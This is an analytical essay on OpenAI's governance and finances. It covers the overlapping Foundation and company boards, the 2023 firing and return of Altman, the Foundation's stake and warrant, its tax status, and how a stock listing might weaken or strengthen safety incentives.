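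From 2019 to 2025, the nonprofit's board governed all of OpenAI. Another argument for having nearly the same people on both boards is that it stays closer to that arrangement than two boards with different members would. But the old board put the mission first on every subject, while the current directors must also weigh stockholders' financial interests whenever they act for the company.

The argument about information is weaker than it looks, because Kolter and Christiano can attend the company's board meetings without being directors of it, and other Foundation directors could do the same. The remaining argument is about deadlock, but some deadlocks are desirable, since the Foundation has approval rights so that it can refuse a plan. Its directors are unlikely to refuse a plan they have just adopted as directors of the company.

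### The case against

Eyes on OpenAI, a coalition of more than 60 California nonprofits, wanted a complete separation, in which the attorneys general would make OpenAI transfer its assets to an independent nonprofit. Its model was Blue Cross of California, a nonprofit health insurer that moved its assets into a for-profit subsidiary in the 1990s and later gave more than $3 billion in stock to two foundations. One coalition member, Judith Bell of the San Francisco Foundation, saw "a bazillion conflicts of interest" in OpenAI's restructuring, according to Route Fifty's *OpenAI just cut a deal with California* (2025).

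That would have solved the problem of dual loyalty, but a foundation that merely received stock would have had no special power over how OpenAI builds AI. The coalition cared most about the charity's money, whereas Not For Private Gain focuses on control. To preserve control, it would be better to keep the Foundation's rights and change who exercises them. If four of the nine directors who sit on both boards left only the company's board, six of the Foundation's 11 directors would have no duty to stockholders. Nothing in the 2025 agreements prevents this, and the Foundation could fill the empty company seats with whomever it liked.

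Taylor's testimony at the Musk trial, in which he called the nonprofit a "grantmaking organization", gives the critics some support. He chairs both boards, so he has more say than anyone over when the Foundation discusses its oversight of the company. A single answer under questioning is weak evidence of how he runs those meetings. Still, when the same people meet as two boards, they could easily think of oversight as the company board's job and of the Foundation as the place where they give money away.

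### How the board of 2023 lost

OpenAI did not have this problem when its board dismissed Altman on 17 November 2023. It had only one board, whose duty was to the mission. Three of the six directors were outsiders, and they and Ilya Sutskever, OpenAI's chief scientist, cast the four votes to dismiss him.

The directors also removed Brockman as chair. Giles (2023) reported that evening, in *The exodus from OpenAI grows after CEO Sam Altman is pushed out*, that Brockman learned of this on a video call and resigned within hours. Investors began pressing for Altman's return. Shortly after midnight on Monday 20 November, Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, announced that Altman, Brockman and some colleagues would join Microsoft. Before seven that morning, according to The Information's *OpenAI's PR Challenge*, OpenAI's staff were threatening in a letter to quit unless the board resigned,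 and Sutskever had signed it. By the end of Tuesday the directors had agreed to take Altman back.

Brockman says in Briefly's *OpenAI's president talks about the 5 chaotic days after Sam Altman's firing* that about 95% of employees eventually signed. If they had left, the directors would have kept undisputed control of the company, but it would have had almost no employees.

A threat to resign is more credible when people have somewhere to go. Nadella offered a job to anyone who wanted to leave, and Fortune (2023) judged that this "forced the board's hand". Microsoft also had rights to much of OpenAI's technology, so the staff could have continued similar work there. Without Nadella's offer, hundreds of people would have had to look for jobs separately, and some would probably have decided not to resign.

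The staff also had money at stake. They were about to sell some of their shares to investors in a deal that valued OpenAI at $86 billion, and the deal was unlikely to go ahead without Altman and most of his colleagues. After his return, employees got an extra month to decide whether to sell.

OpenAI and some of its former employees disagree about how much the money mattered. In May 2025 OpenAI told California's attorney general that employees had supported Altman because of the mission. Former employees quoted in *What OpenAI Told California's Attorney General* point instead to financial incentives and distrust inside the company. Each account may be true of some employees. An employee who believed in Altman and also hoped to sell $2 million of stock could sign the petition without deciding which reason was stronger, so the petition is weak evidence of how staff would act if the mission conflicted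 with their financial interests.

The directors weakened their own position by saying publicly only that Altman had not been "consistently candid" with them, which gave employees and investors little reason to take their side. A board that explained itself, had a respected successor ready and had spoken to Microsoft beforehand might have held out. But it would have faced the same three pressures, and separating the boards would not have removed any of them. Apart from Altman, D'Angelo is the only current director who was on the board at the time.

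### How employees made Brockman back down

Employees can also push OpenAI's leaders in a direction that safety advocates would welcome. Brockman and his wife had promised $50 million to Leading the Future, a super PAC (a political committee that may raise and spend unlimited sums) that campaigned in the 2026 midterm elections against candidates who favored stricter AI regulation. *Greg Brockman backs out of a second $25m donation* (Stan, 2026) reports that at the end of September 2026, after giving half, Brockman told staff he had no plans to give the rest and called the matter "so much of a distraction".

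Pressure from staff seems to have played a large part. *How employees forced OpenAI's president to back down* (Lovely, 2026), a Semafor exclusive based on internal Slack messages, traces the episode to 1 June, when Jason Kwon showed employees a draft blog post on the company's approach to AI policy and politics. There was also plenty of criticism from outside. *OpenAI President Reportedly Pulls Support From Controversial AI Super PAC* (Yildirim, 2026) attributes the change to "intense backlash", so staff pressure may not have been the only cause.

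No board had to decide anything, because the money was Brockman's own. Employees got what they wanted on the issue of political opposition to AI regulation. The safety clause probably does not cover that issue, and the Foundation is not known to have acted on it. The employees' position also went against their apparent financial interest, since lighter regulation would presumably raise the value of their shares.

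However, the victory required little sacrifice. Nobody had to threaten to resign, OpenAI lost no revenue, and Brockman saved $25 million. Employees would be much harder to rally behind a Foundation board that had just dismissed a popular chief executive or delayed the company's main product, particularly if their shares were falling.

### Which of these pressures a listing would change

A listing would make it financially easier for many employees to leave. Employees of a private company usually can't sell their shares until the company arranges a sale. Fortune (2026) noted that staff at Google and Meta can sometimes sell their stock within months, and that listings would bring big paydays for employees of OpenAI and Anthropic. Someone who has already sold $5 million of stock can afford to resign in protest, but can also afford to ignore a petition or support a safety decision that hurts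 the share price. Employees whose stock has yet to vest (become theirs to keep) would still lose it by leaving. The threat to resign would therefore become more credible, but it would be less certain that nearly everyone would join in.

Microsoft's offer would be difficult to repeat, mostly for reasons unrelated to the listing. OpenAI had about 770 employees in 2023 and now has thousands, too many for another company to hire in a weekend. The most valuable researchers could still leave as a group, and Google or Meta, for example, could offer them stock that is easy to sell.

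The pressure from a pending share sale should weaken in the long run. In 2023 a single deal at an agreed price depended on what the board did next. Once the shares trade every day, a bad decision lowers their price, but shareholders can still sell.

Until then, the listing is itself a pending share sale, far bigger than the one in 2023. If the Foundation dismissed the chief executive a month before the offering, the offering would almost certainly be postponed, and every employee with shares would know that the dismissal was the reason. The danger would continue after trading began, because companies typically bar employees from selling for up to 180 days after a listing. The Foundation's control will therefore be hardest to use from now until those restrictions end, probably in late 2027 or 2028.

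A listing would also give dissenting directors new leverage. If a director of a listed company resigns over a disagreement about how it operates, SEC rules require the company to describe the disagreement publicly within four business days and to publish any letter the director writes about it. A director of OpenAI Group who thought the board was neglecting the mission could therefore force the company to disclose the dispute by resigning. Kolter and Christiano could not do this because they are only observers on the company's board.

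## What the Foundation owns and what a listing would do to it

The Foundation has far more money at stake in a listing than any employee. It oversees OpenAI Group and is also one of the company's largest investors, and almost all its wealth is in the company. It owns ordinary shares and a warrant, which entitles it to more shares if the share price rises far enough.

### The shares

The Foundation started 2025 with $14 million and ended it as the largest charity in the United States by assets, ahead of Harvard University. Its 26% stake in OpenAI Group was worth about $130 billion at the recapitalization and $140.2 billion by the end of December. The tax filing that Slashdot describes adds $26.8 billion in rights to shares, for a total of $167 billion.

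By September 2026, the campaign Not For Private Gain put the Foundation's stake at "close to $200 billion". The rise in the value of the shares had more than offset the Foundation's loss through dilution. The campaign estimates that the Foundation owns 22.3% of the company, which is worth $190 billion at the March valuation. If the funding round reported in November goes ahead at $1.4 trillion, the stake will be worth about $305 billion.

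Each of these figures applies the price a few investors agreed to pay for new shares to every share in the company. None is a market price, and the Foundation could not have sold $190 billion of stock at the March price. New investors in private companies often get extra protections, such as the right to recover their money first, so their shares can be worth more than ordinary ones.

### The warrant

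OpenAI promises the Foundation "significant additional equity" if the share price increases more than tenfold "after 15 years". Not For Private Gain interprets "after 15 years" as any time within the 15 years, but it could also mean that only the price at the end counts.

Suppose OpenAI Group had 5 billion shares at $100 each in October 2025, for a total value of $500 billion. The warrant pays out once the share price passes $1,000. If the company has issued no new shares by then, it is worth $5 trillion, and the Foundation's 1.3 billion shares have risen from $130 billion to $1.3 trillion. If it has issued 40% more shares, it is worth $7 trillion at the same price. Because the trigger is the share price, OpenAI can't reach it just by raising money and growing larger.

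Going by the valuations before new money in March and in the round reported in November, a share would already be worth about 2.3 times its October 2025 price. It would still have to rise a little more than fourfold, which would value the company at about $6 trillion if the number of shares stayed the same.

OpenAI has not disclosed how many shares the warrant covers or whether the Foundation must pay anything for them, but a rough minimum can be calculated from the tax filing. It values the Foundation's 26% stake at $140.2 billion and the warrant at $26.8 billion, which equals about 5% of the company if both values assume the same share price. A right to a share that depends on tenfold growth can't be worth more than the share itself, so the warrant should cover at least that 5%. In the example, that would be 250 million shares, worth $250 billion when the price reaches $1,000.

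### Whether the Foundation received fair value

The Foundation gave up its right to all profits above the investors' caps in exchange for these holdings. Mowshowitz, in *OpenAI Moves To Complete Potentially The Largest Theft In Human History*, argued that the Foundation had previously held most of the profit interests in a company worth well over $500 billion. According to Transformer's *What you need to know about the OpenAI restructure*, he thought a fair deal would have left the Foundation with more than half the shares. OpenAI responds that the Foundation also has the warrant.

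The dispute depends on how likely enormous profits are. Suppose the investors' caps added up to $1 trillion (the real total is not public), the nonprofit had 2% of everything below the caps, and the warrant covers 5% of the company. If we ignore later dilution, the two deals compare as follows.

| Eventual value of the company | Nonprofit's part under the old structure | Foundation's part now |
|---|---|---|
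| $500 billion | $10 billion | $130 billion |
| $10 trillion | About $9 trillion | About $3 trillion |

The new deal is much better for the Foundation if OpenAI is an ordinary success and much worse if OpenAI comes to dominate the economy. With these numbers, the old rights were worth more on average if the $10 trillion outcome had more than roughly a 2% chance. OpenAI's leaders say that AGI is close, so they presumably think the chance is higher than that.

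OpenAI has two good replies. First, it says investors at this scale wanted conventional stock, so a company that kept the caps might never have become so valuable. Second, the old rights had produced no money to give away, and a charity can probably do more good with its first $100 billion than with its ninth trillion. At an OpenAI Forum event in October 2025, Joshua Achiam of OpenAI said that with the new resources "great things can start happening much sooner".

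The size of the nonprofit's stake seems to have come from bargaining. Not For Private Gain estimates that the $30 billion stake reported in January 2025 was between 9% and 19% of the company. By September, *Statement on OpenAI's Nonprofit and PBC* (Taylor, 2025) promised a stake worth more than $100 billion. OpenAI's valuation rose in those months, but the nonprofit's percentage also rose while the attorneys general were reviewing the deal.

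Aguilar and Bracy object that no independent appraiser confirmed the exchange was fair, and warn investors that a court or regulator could still order OpenAI Group to give the Foundation more shares. Raising the Foundation's stake from 22.3% to 50% with new shares would dilute every other stockholder's stake by about 36%. Such an order seems unlikely now that both attorneys general have agreed not to object to the recapitalization, but the dilution would be large enough that investors should expect the registration statement to discuss the risk.

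### A 5% stake for the US government

In the summer of 2026 OpenAI proposed that several AI companies each give the US government 5% of their equity. As of September it had not said whether its own 5% would be new shares or existing ones, possibly the Foundation's. At a valuation of $852 billion, 5% of OpenAI is worth about $43 billion.

| Source of the government's shares | Cost to the Foundation | Cost to other stockholders | Foundation's stake afterwards |
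|---|---|---|---|
| New shares | $9.5 billion | $33 billion | 21.2% |
| The Foundation's own shares | $43 billion | Nothing | 17.3% |

Not For Private Gain pointed out that using the Foundation's shares would give OpenAI Group an advantage over competitors, because its other investors would not be diluted. It would also be hard to justify, because although a charity may give money to a government for public purposes, the Foundation would be paying $33 billion that private investors would otherwise have paid. The campaign asked OpenAI to confirm that the shares would not come from the Foundation.

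New shares would be fairer, but the government would then have a financial interest in a company whose models it tests and may later regulate. It would have the same conflict as the Foundation, which loses money when it slows the company down.

### What a listing would change

After a listing, the Foundation's shares in OpenAI Group would have a market price every trading day. Critics could compare the Foundation's current wealth with its grants, and its directors could see how much a safety decision had cost. If OpenAI Group delayed a model and the shares fell by 5%, a $190 billion stake would lose $9.5 billion. A delay costs money today too, but nobody can say how much until the next funding round.

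A listing would also make it far easier for the Foundation to sell shares. Large holders usually face the same temporary ban on selling, known as a lock-up, as employees. After that, SEC rules let a holder with control over the company sell up to 1% of a class of shares every three months without registering the sale, or more if trading is heavy. At a valuation of $1.4 trillion, with a single class of shares, 1% would be worth $14 billion, more than the Foundation would give away in ten years at the rate it now plans.

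The directors' inside knowledge is a harder restriction on the Foundation's sales. Members of the Safety and Security Committee may learn of a dangerous test result weeks before investors do. If the Foundation sold $5 billion of stock and the committee then halted a release, the sale would look like insider trading and might be. The usual solution is to schedule sales in advance, when the seller has no such information. The Foundation would need such a schedule more than most investors do, because its own committee can cause bad news by halting a release.

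### How much the Foundation gives away

The Foundation has committed $25 billion, with no deadline, to curing diseases and to "AI resilience", which means protecting society from the risks of AI. It also planned to spend at least $1 billion in the year from March 2026.

| | Grants | Assets | Grants as a share of assets |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2024 | $7.6 million | $14 million | 54% |
| 2025 | $41 million | $167 billion | 0.02% |
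| Year from March 2026 (planned) | At least $1 billion | About $190 billion | 0.5% |
| A 5% payout, for comparison | $9.5 billion | About $190 billion | 5% |

The 2025 figure is a little unfair, since the Foundation received its shares only two months before the year ended. The 2026 plan seems to be on schedule. IT Home, a Chinese technology site, reported in early December that the Foundation had approved $1 billion in grants over the previous eight months and paid out several hundred million. At $1 billion a year, though, the Foundation would take 25 years to spend the $25 billion.

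A new grantmaker with few staff would probably waste a lot of money if it tried to spend $9.5 billion at once. Waiting also leaves it more to give if its shares keep rising. These are reasonable arguments for delaying grants for medical research but poor ones for delaying grants for AI resilience, because protections are most useful before the dangerous systems arrive. Not For Private Gain made a similar point about the slow start, given how soon Altman expects AGI.

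Critics also doubt that the grants are independent of the company. Catherine Bracy, a leader of the Eyes on OpenAI coalition, called the Foundation "a glorified corporate social responsibility program" in the Chronicle of Philanthropy's *Why the $130 Billion OpenAI Foundation Has Other Nonprofits on Edge* (2026). In June the Foundation became a founding partner of RAISE US, which helps American workers adapt to AI. Amazon, Anthropic and Microsoft appear to have paid for the same partnership with company funds, so the Foundation may have paid a cost that OpenAI Group would otherwise have paid itself.

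Some evidence points the other way. PICO California, a community organizing network that belongs to the coalition, received $450,000 from the Foundation and told the Chronicle of Philanthropy that the grant carried no special restrictions on advocacy. It planned to remain active in the coalition. A large grant to researchers who look for dangers in OpenAI's own models would be a more revealing test.

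### Public charity or private foundation

The Foundation does not have to pay out 5% a year because, despite its name, it is not a private foundation. As PolicyRisk explains, US tax law treats every charity as a private foundation unless it qualifies as a public charity, for instance by having broad public support or running a school. OpenAI's *Return of Organization Exempt From Income Tax* for 2024 describes the nonprofit as a charity "other than a private foundation". Some commentators speculated that the recapitalization had changed this, but Aprill concludes in *Is OpenAI Foundation a Private Foundation?* that the Foundation still qualifies as a public charity.

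If the Foundation lost that status, the payout rule would require it to spend roughly $9.5 billion a year on grants and related expenses. It could raise the money by selling shares. If it sold 5% of its remaining shares each year for ten years, its stake would fall from 22.3% to about 13%, before any dilution, and it would still appoint the board.

The limit on business holdings would do far more damage. According to the Longterm Wiki summary of guidance from the Internal Revenue Service (IRS), a private foundation generally may not hold more than 20% of a company's voting stock, and its insiders' holdings count toward the limit. The limit rises to 35% if someone unrelated controls the company, but here the Foundation has control. Tax regulations normally measure voting stock by its power to elect directors, and Class N has all of that power, so selling a few percent of the company would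 not be enough. The Foundation would probably have to give up control, usually within five years, or pay penalty taxes that can reach 200% of the value of the excess holding.

The Foundation could seek an exemption from the payout rule and the holdings limit. Both exclude investments that a foundation makes for its charitable purpose, provided that earning money is not a significant purpose. The Foundation could argue that it holds OpenAI Group stock to keep AGI safe, but Taylor has publicly described the shares as a source of money for philanthropy, which would make that argument difficult.

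Critics who want the Foundation to spend more should therefore be wary of asking the IRS to reclassify it. Reclassification would require the 5% payout, but the Foundation would probably lose control of OpenAI. It would be much better for the board to adopt a 5% target voluntarily, which it can do without changing the Foundation's tax status.

Diversifying could bring its own tax problem. The test for broad public support compares donations from the public with a charity's total support, which includes dividends and interest but excludes gains from selling shares. If the Foundation relies on this test, it can sell stock and give the money away without hurting its result. If it put $50 billion into bonds, the interest could exceed its donations many times over and make it a private foundation, unless it qualified as a public charity in some other way.

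### Whether the stake gives the Foundation a reason to prefer speed

*The Anatomy of Nonprofit Control of Business Enterprise* (2025) distinguishes nonprofits that control a business to earn money for charity from those that control one to keep it faithful to a social purpose. It argues that a business controlled for a social purpose needs protection from investors with a financial interest. The Foundation is trying to do both with OpenAI, so it is itself one of those investors.

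OpenAI presents this as a strength. "The more OpenAI succeeds as a company", Taylor wrote, the more the stake will be worth and the more the nonprofit can spend on philanthropy. A disaster would destroy much of that value, so the Foundation has a financial reason to prevent one. It can also be more patient than a fund that must show results every quarter.

OpenAI Group would pay for only part of the harm it caused, which weakens this argument. In the earlier example, three more months of testing cost the company $2 billion and save it $0.5 billion on average, while the public saves $5 billion. The Foundation owns 22.3% of the company, so its share is about $450 million of the cost and about $110 million of the company's savings. As an investor, it should want the model released without the extra testing, but as guardian of the mission, it should insist on the tests. A bigger or smaller stake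 would not change its interest as an investor, because the shares align the Foundation with the other stockholders and not with the public.

Unlike ordinary investors, the Foundation's directors do not get richer when the shares it owns rise. The safety clause also forbids OpenAI Group's directors to consider the financial interests of stockholders, including the Foundation, on safety issues. But the clause does not stop a Foundation director from counting grants as part of the mission, which Taylor says OpenAI will advance "through both the business and the Foundation". A committee member could sincerely reason that a delay that costs $9.5 billion in share value also deprives sick people of nine years of medical grants. That argument would be harder to resist than greed because it looks like concern for humanity.

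Not For Private Gain's main concern is the warrant, which it says could bias the committee toward speed when the public needs caution. The effect is probably small for now, because a three-month delay in 2027 should matter little to the share price in 2040, while an accident could matter a great deal. The incentive would be stronger for a director who believed that the first company to build AGI will capture most of the profits. It would be strongest when the share price was just below the threshold. In the example, at a price of $990, a further rise of just over 1% would bring the Foundation another $250 billion.

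### Whether selling the shares would make the Foundation a better overseer

Eyes on OpenAI wants the Foundation to diversify in case the AI boom collapses. Selling about 13% of its shares at the March valuation would cover the $25 billion commitment and leave the Foundation with more than 19% of the company. It would then still have the money for its promised grants if the shares fell by 60%.

This would also help with oversight. Someone who has promised money to hospitals and has only OpenAI stock to pay for it will be alarmed if the price falls. If several years of grants were already held in cash, the committee could halt a release without putting those grants at risk. The Foundation would still lose money on its remaining shares, but the loss would be less urgent.

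An attorney general might object to a very large sale. Jones's *Enterprise Foundations* describes how Pennsylvania's attorney general went to court when a charitable trust tried to sell its controlling stake in the chocolate maker Hershey, and the trust backed down. The Foundation would be in a stronger position than the trust was, because it could sell its ordinary shares and keep control through Class N.

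The warrant makes a complete sale less attractive than it seems. If the Foundation sold all its ordinary shares but kept the warrant, it would lose little if the share price collapsed and gain nothing from modest growth, but it would collect hundreds of billions of dollars if the price rose tenfold. That would reward big risks, which is a bad incentive for an organization whose job is to prevent catastrophes. To be free of financial pressure, the Foundation would also have to give up the warrant or exchange it for something that does not depend on the share price.

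## How public investors could press a company they do not control

Public investors will have no say in who sits on OpenAI Group's board after a listing, because the Foundation appoints every director. But they can sell their shares. If many of them do, the share price falls, and OpenAI gets less for each share it issues to help pay for data centers and staff. Selling could therefore influence OpenAI even if investors disagree about what they want from the company.

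### The price of new capital

If OpenAI Group were worth $1.25 trillion and sold $50 billion of new shares, the buyers would get 3.8% of the company. If the price had first fallen by 30%, they would get 5.4%. The existing owners would dislike being left with a smaller share, but they could tolerate it. It would be much worse if investors refused to buy at all, because a company that spends more than it earns would then have to shrink. Directors who fear this have a reason to keep investors happy long before they need the money.

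Only a few private investors have this power now. According to Bloomberg's *OpenAI Valued at $852 Billion After Mega $122 Billion Round* (2026), Amazon, Nvidia and SoftBank agreed to supply $110 billion of the $122 billion OpenAI raised in March. Amazon will pay $35 billion of its $50 billion only if OpenAI goes public or reaches a technological milestone, so some of the pressure to list comes from a private investor. Private deals have also included revenue targets. Capital Brief reported that in 2024 the investment firm Thrive Capital got an option to invest another $1 billion at the same valuation if OpenAI met its revenue goal.

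### Pay in shares

A lower share price also makes employees poorer. If the price falls by 30%, someone with $2 million of unvested stock is left with $1.4 million, and OpenAI has to offer recruits 43% more shares to give them the same value. Managers have good reason to worry about this, since their best researchers can easily find work at a competitor.

This pressure is weaker when private investors buy shares from employees, because OpenAI chooses the date and agrees on the price beforehand. *Greg Brockman Brushes Off OpenAI Leadership Changes Amid Shake-Up* (Hunt, 2026) described a $7 billion sale of this kind in August.

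The timing of executives' stock may matter as much as the amount. *Equity Vesting and Investment* (Edmans, Fang and Lewellen, 2017) found that when more of a chief executive's stock was about to vest, companies slowed the growth of their research and other investment, and were more likely to narrowly beat analysts' forecasts. Grants made years earlier determine how much stock vests in a given year, so the amount has little to do with the company's current prospects. OpenAI could reduce this risk at little expense by making its executives wait many years for their shares.

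### Forecasts, campaigns and lawsuits

A listed company reports its results every three months. Analysts at banks and research firms publish forecasts beforehand, and if the company falls short of them, its shares often drop even if it grew. Executives therefore try to meet a target that outsiders set, although they influence that target through the guidance they give.

Private investors see OpenAI's numbers less often than public investors would, and the numbers are less reliable. Landymore (2026), in *OpenAI Is Hitting Serious Financial Trouble*, relays a *Financial Times* report that in September OpenAI put its annualized revenue at $50 billion, nearly $20 billion less than it had told investors a month earlier. Annualized revenue extends the revenue from a shorter period to a full year, so it depends heavily on the period chosen. In December Friar said that OpenAI's advertising had reached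 an annualized $3 billion, which was its Cyber Monday revenue of $8.2 million multiplied by 365, though she warned against overselling the figure. Regular reports under accounting rules would be an improvement for both investors and the Foundation.

News about OpenAI's revenue already moves AI stocks. They fell in October after the lower figure became public (Wheatley, 2026, *AI stocks crumble on report that OpenAI's annualized revenue is much lower*), and again on 4 December after a report that OpenAI was missing its targets. CoreWeave, which rents out computing power for AI, fell 12% that day and Nvidia fell 8%, though Nvidia's chief executive had also just faced a Senate hearing (Forlini, 2026, *OpenAI’s revenue growth rate is reportedly stagnating after GPT-6.2’s disappointing debut*). After a listing, such news would lower OpenAI's own share price too.

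Activist investors buy a small stake in a company and campaign publicly for changes, such as lower costs or new directors. They usually threaten a vote to replace the board, but that threat would be nearly useless at OpenAI Group. Even 1% of the company would cost $12.5 billion, more than most activist funds manage. An activist could still publish an unflattering comparison of OpenAI's spending with a competitor's, and other investors might read it and sell. Large private investors can call the directors, and in November 2023 they pressed the board to take Altman back.

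To win a securities lawsuit, stockholders have to show that the company misled them, not just that a safety decision cost them money. An executive might, for instance, have described a model as on schedule after it had failed its tests. When a large company's shares drop suddenly, law firms look for statements like that, and companies often settle. The threat of a lawsuit could improve safety if executives promised fewer release dates, which would make delays easier, but it might also lead them to discourage staff from putting their worries in writing. Private investors can sue for fraud as well, though an investor who hopes to join the next funding round has a reason not to.

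### Brockman's memo on revenue

OpenAI's managers have begun to adapt before the company has public investors. On 3 December 2026, Brockman told staff in a memo that the company's main measure would be "time-discounted revenue" instead of weekly users. *OpenAI Tells Staff Revenue Is Its New 'North Star' as IPO Nears* (Faisal, 2026) quotes Bloomberg's report that Brockman wanted OpenAI to "lean into the pressures that correlate with running a disciplined business" and to "resist those which get in the way of the mission".

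Time-discounted revenue is expected future revenue converted into its value today. With a discount rate *r*, revenue *R* expected in *t* years counts as *R* / (1 + *r*)^*t*. OpenAI has not published its rate. At a rate of 20%, for example, $1 billion expected in one year counts as $833 million, and $1 billion expected in five years counts as $402 million.

Taken literally, this measure is more favorable to safety than it sounds. At the same rate, delaying a $1 billion contract by two weeks for extra tests costs about $7 million, while an accident that drove customers away for years would cost billions. A delay becomes expensive when it permanently sends customers to a competitor. But the measure leaves out harm to anyone other than OpenAI, and Brockman combined it with a short horizon. Constantin reports that Brockman told staff to plan around six months, because "two years is an eternity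 in AI". A safety project that needs three years would do badly under both the measure and the six-month horizon.

Brockman made an exception for some long-term work, such as using AI to develop drugs. According to *OpenAI冲刺IPO* (2026), from the Chinese news site 凤凰网, he also called staying at the frontier of general reasoning models the company's most consistent investment, and expected those models to be the main basis of its revenue for the next two years. The Safety and Security Committee is also most likely to have to hold back these models, so the demand for revenue would be strongest for the models to which the safety clause matters most.

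The memo also affects who benefits from AI first. Brockman wrote that OpenAI would "sometimes build for people and companies who can pay" before it could offer a capability to everyone (quoted in Neely, 2026, *When the growth story becomes a revenue story (OpenAI)*). The free version of ChatGPT will remain. Serving paying customers first is normal for a business and lawful when directors balance the mission against profit, but the Foundation could reasonably ask how long everyone else should expect to wait.

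In the published passages, Brockman did not explain how staff should recognize pressure that gets in the way of the mission. An engineer who wants two more weeks of testing can look up the revenue that the delay puts at stake, but can only guess how much it would benefit the mission. Since the safety clause does not bind employees, Brockman could fix much of this problem by telling them to give revenue no weight in safety decisions.

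### OpenAI's finances and the smaller funding round

The *Wall Street Journal* published its report on OpenAI's missed targets on the day of the memo. Lichtenberg (2026) gives the report's main figures and *The Information*'s estimate of OpenAI's spending in *OpenAI’s ‘leader in waiting’ Greg Brockman on going public*. The funding target comes from a *Financial Times* report of 30 October, which Dina (2026) summarized in *OpenAI funding round target cut to $20bn as investors pull back*.

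| | Plan or earlier target | Latest report |
|---|---|---|
| Annualized revenue at the end of November 2026 | About $62 billion | About $50 billion, flat for two months |
| Cash burned in 2026 | $25 billion | $45 billion |
| Private funding round | $30 billion at a valuation of $1.4 trillion | $20 billion at $1.25 trillion |

(The $62 billion is an estimate based on the *Journal*'s statement that revenue was nearly 20% below the internal outlook for the quarter.) Some coverage in November still gave the funding round's original size and valuation. By then OpenAI had raised the first $11 billion at the lower valuation, according to *OpenAI reportedly raises $11B in new funding at $1.25T valuation* (Deutscher, 2026). A month later it was still struggling to raise the rest.

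A person familiar with OpenAI's finances told *Fortune* that it has $130 billion on its balance sheet, enough to last almost three years at this year's rate of spending. But it had an operating loss of $13.5 billion in its latest reported quarter, and its losses may grow. Business Chief's *Why are OpenAI’s Executives Divided on its IPO?* cites predictions that it will burn more than $200 billion before it starts to generate cash. It will probably have to ask investors for tens of billions more.

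Investors have become harder to please. In the summer of 2025 they wanted five times as many shares as OpenAI was selling, and some early backers were frustrated to get so few, according to Fortune (2025). In late 2026 they complained that OpenAI was spending too fast and that they could learn too little about its finances. By then AI stocks had fallen, and Anthropic's listing had given investors another place to put their money.

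Financial pressure can also favor caution. Wealth Professional's *OpenAI’s mega raise tests how much AI hype money can buy* reports that OpenAI scrapped its Sora video app and a planned erotic chatbot as it focused on tools for developers and businesses. Many safety advocates would have welcomed the chatbot's cancellation.

### Altman's reasons for postponing the listing

On 11 September Altman told *Fortune* that "given everything happening with safety", it would be "an ill-advised moment to go public", and that OpenAI felt no pressure to list. *OpenAI’s IPO wait grows longer as AI safety fears mount* (Estrada, 2026) explains that the researcher Jacob Coxon had just resigned from Anthropic, warning that people building AI believed it could kill everyone by the end of the decade. Calls to slow down had followed.

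There are other plausible reasons for the delay. The most obvious is money, since OpenAI cut the revenue figure it gave investors by more than a quarter that same month, which left it poorly placed to sell shares to the public. OpenAI may also not have been ready, as Business Chief reported earlier in the year that Altman and Friar were divided over the listing. Altman may also have wanted a higher valuation, as press reports claimed in June, and he had said in December 2025 that he was "0%" excited about running a public company (Rogelberg, 2025, *Sam Altman says he’s ‘0%’ excited to be CEO*).

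The timing suggests that safety was not the only reason for the delay. The first reports of a delay appeared in June, before the Hugging Face break-in and well before Coxon resigned. Garfinkle (2026), in *Sam Altman says OpenAI’s IPO window has been pushed to 2027*, called the safety fears valid but wondered whether it was easier to talk about an apocalyptic future than about present concerns. OpenAI also still needed investors' money after postponing the listing. Within days of Altman's statement, The Information's *OpenAI’s Next Round* reported early talks about private funding at a valuation of $1.2 trillion or more.

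However, OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra less than three weeks later, so it did act on Altman's concern about safety. Safety was probably a real reason for the listing's delay, though the finances would probably have caused one anyway. Altman said that work on safety and cooperation with governments should come first, but he set no condition that outsiders could check. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Delays IPO to First Half of 2027 as Fundraising Continues* (2026) puts the listing only a few months away. If OpenAI keeps to that schedule, Altman should be able to say what has become safer since September.

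### What finance research has found about listed companies

Many executives say they would sacrifice long-term value for short-term results. *The Economic Implications of Corporate Financial Reporting* (Graham, Harvey and Rajgopal, 2005) surveyed 401 financial executives, most of them at listed companies. About 80% said they would cut discretionary spending, such as research, advertising and maintenance, to meet an earnings target. About 55% said they would delay a new project to do so, even if that slightly reduced the company's value. These answers are hypothetical, but people rarely exaggerate their willingness to do this sort of thing.

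*Corporate Investment and Stock Market Listing* (Asker, Farre-Mensa and Ljungqvist, 2015) compared listed companies with private American companies of similar size in the same industries. The private companies invested roughly 7% of their assets a year, and the listed ones roughly 4%. The private companies also responded much more strongly to new opportunities. The gap was largest in industries where share prices react most to earnings news, which suggests that stock market pressure was the cause. However, companies choose whether to list, and those that do may differ from the others in ways that matching by size and industry cannot remove.

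Bernstein (2015), in *Does Going Public Affect Innovation?*, avoided much of this problem by comparing companies that completed a listing with companies that filed for one and then withdrew. Many withdraw because the Nasdaq falls in the two months after they file, which is unrelated to the quality of their research. Using those market movements, he estimated that going public reduced the quality of a company's later patents, as measured by citations, by about 40%. The number of patents hardly changed. Skilled inventors left and those who stayed became less productive, although listed companies partly made up for this by hiring new people and buying technology.

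The evidence is mixed. *Financial Dependence and Innovation* (Acharya and Xu, 2017) found that in industries that rely heavily on outside money, listed companies produced more and better patents than similar private companies. It found no such advantage in industries that can pay for their own research. OpenAI depends heavily on outside money, so a listing might well make its research stronger.

None of these researchers measured safety, and shareholders at most of the companies they studied could vote out the board. It is also unclear what the findings mean for OpenAI's mission. If a listing made OpenAI spend less on research overall, its models might improve more slowly, which many people who worry about AI would welcome. The danger is that managers would cut testing and long-term safety research while protecting spending on the next model. The survey makes this plausible, since executives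 said they would cut spending whose benefits come later, but it is an inference from other industries.

### The case that a listing will erode safety

Critics who expect a listing to make OpenAI less careful are relying on something like the following argument.

1. OpenAI will need money from public investors for years.
2. Most of those investors will prefer returns to safety when the two conflict.
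3. OpenAI's managers will give investors much of what they want.
4. The people who could resist the managers will not resist enough.

OpenAI's need for money is the easiest of these to accept. It will probably last through the years when the company's leaders expect to build AGI. Altman has committed to spending $600 billion over five years, according to Business Chief, which is twelve times OpenAI's current annual revenue. The need could still be temporary. Brockman calls OpenAI "a very simple business" that obtains computing power and resells it at a positive margin. If that margin is wide enough, growth will eventually pay for itself, and investors will have much less influence.

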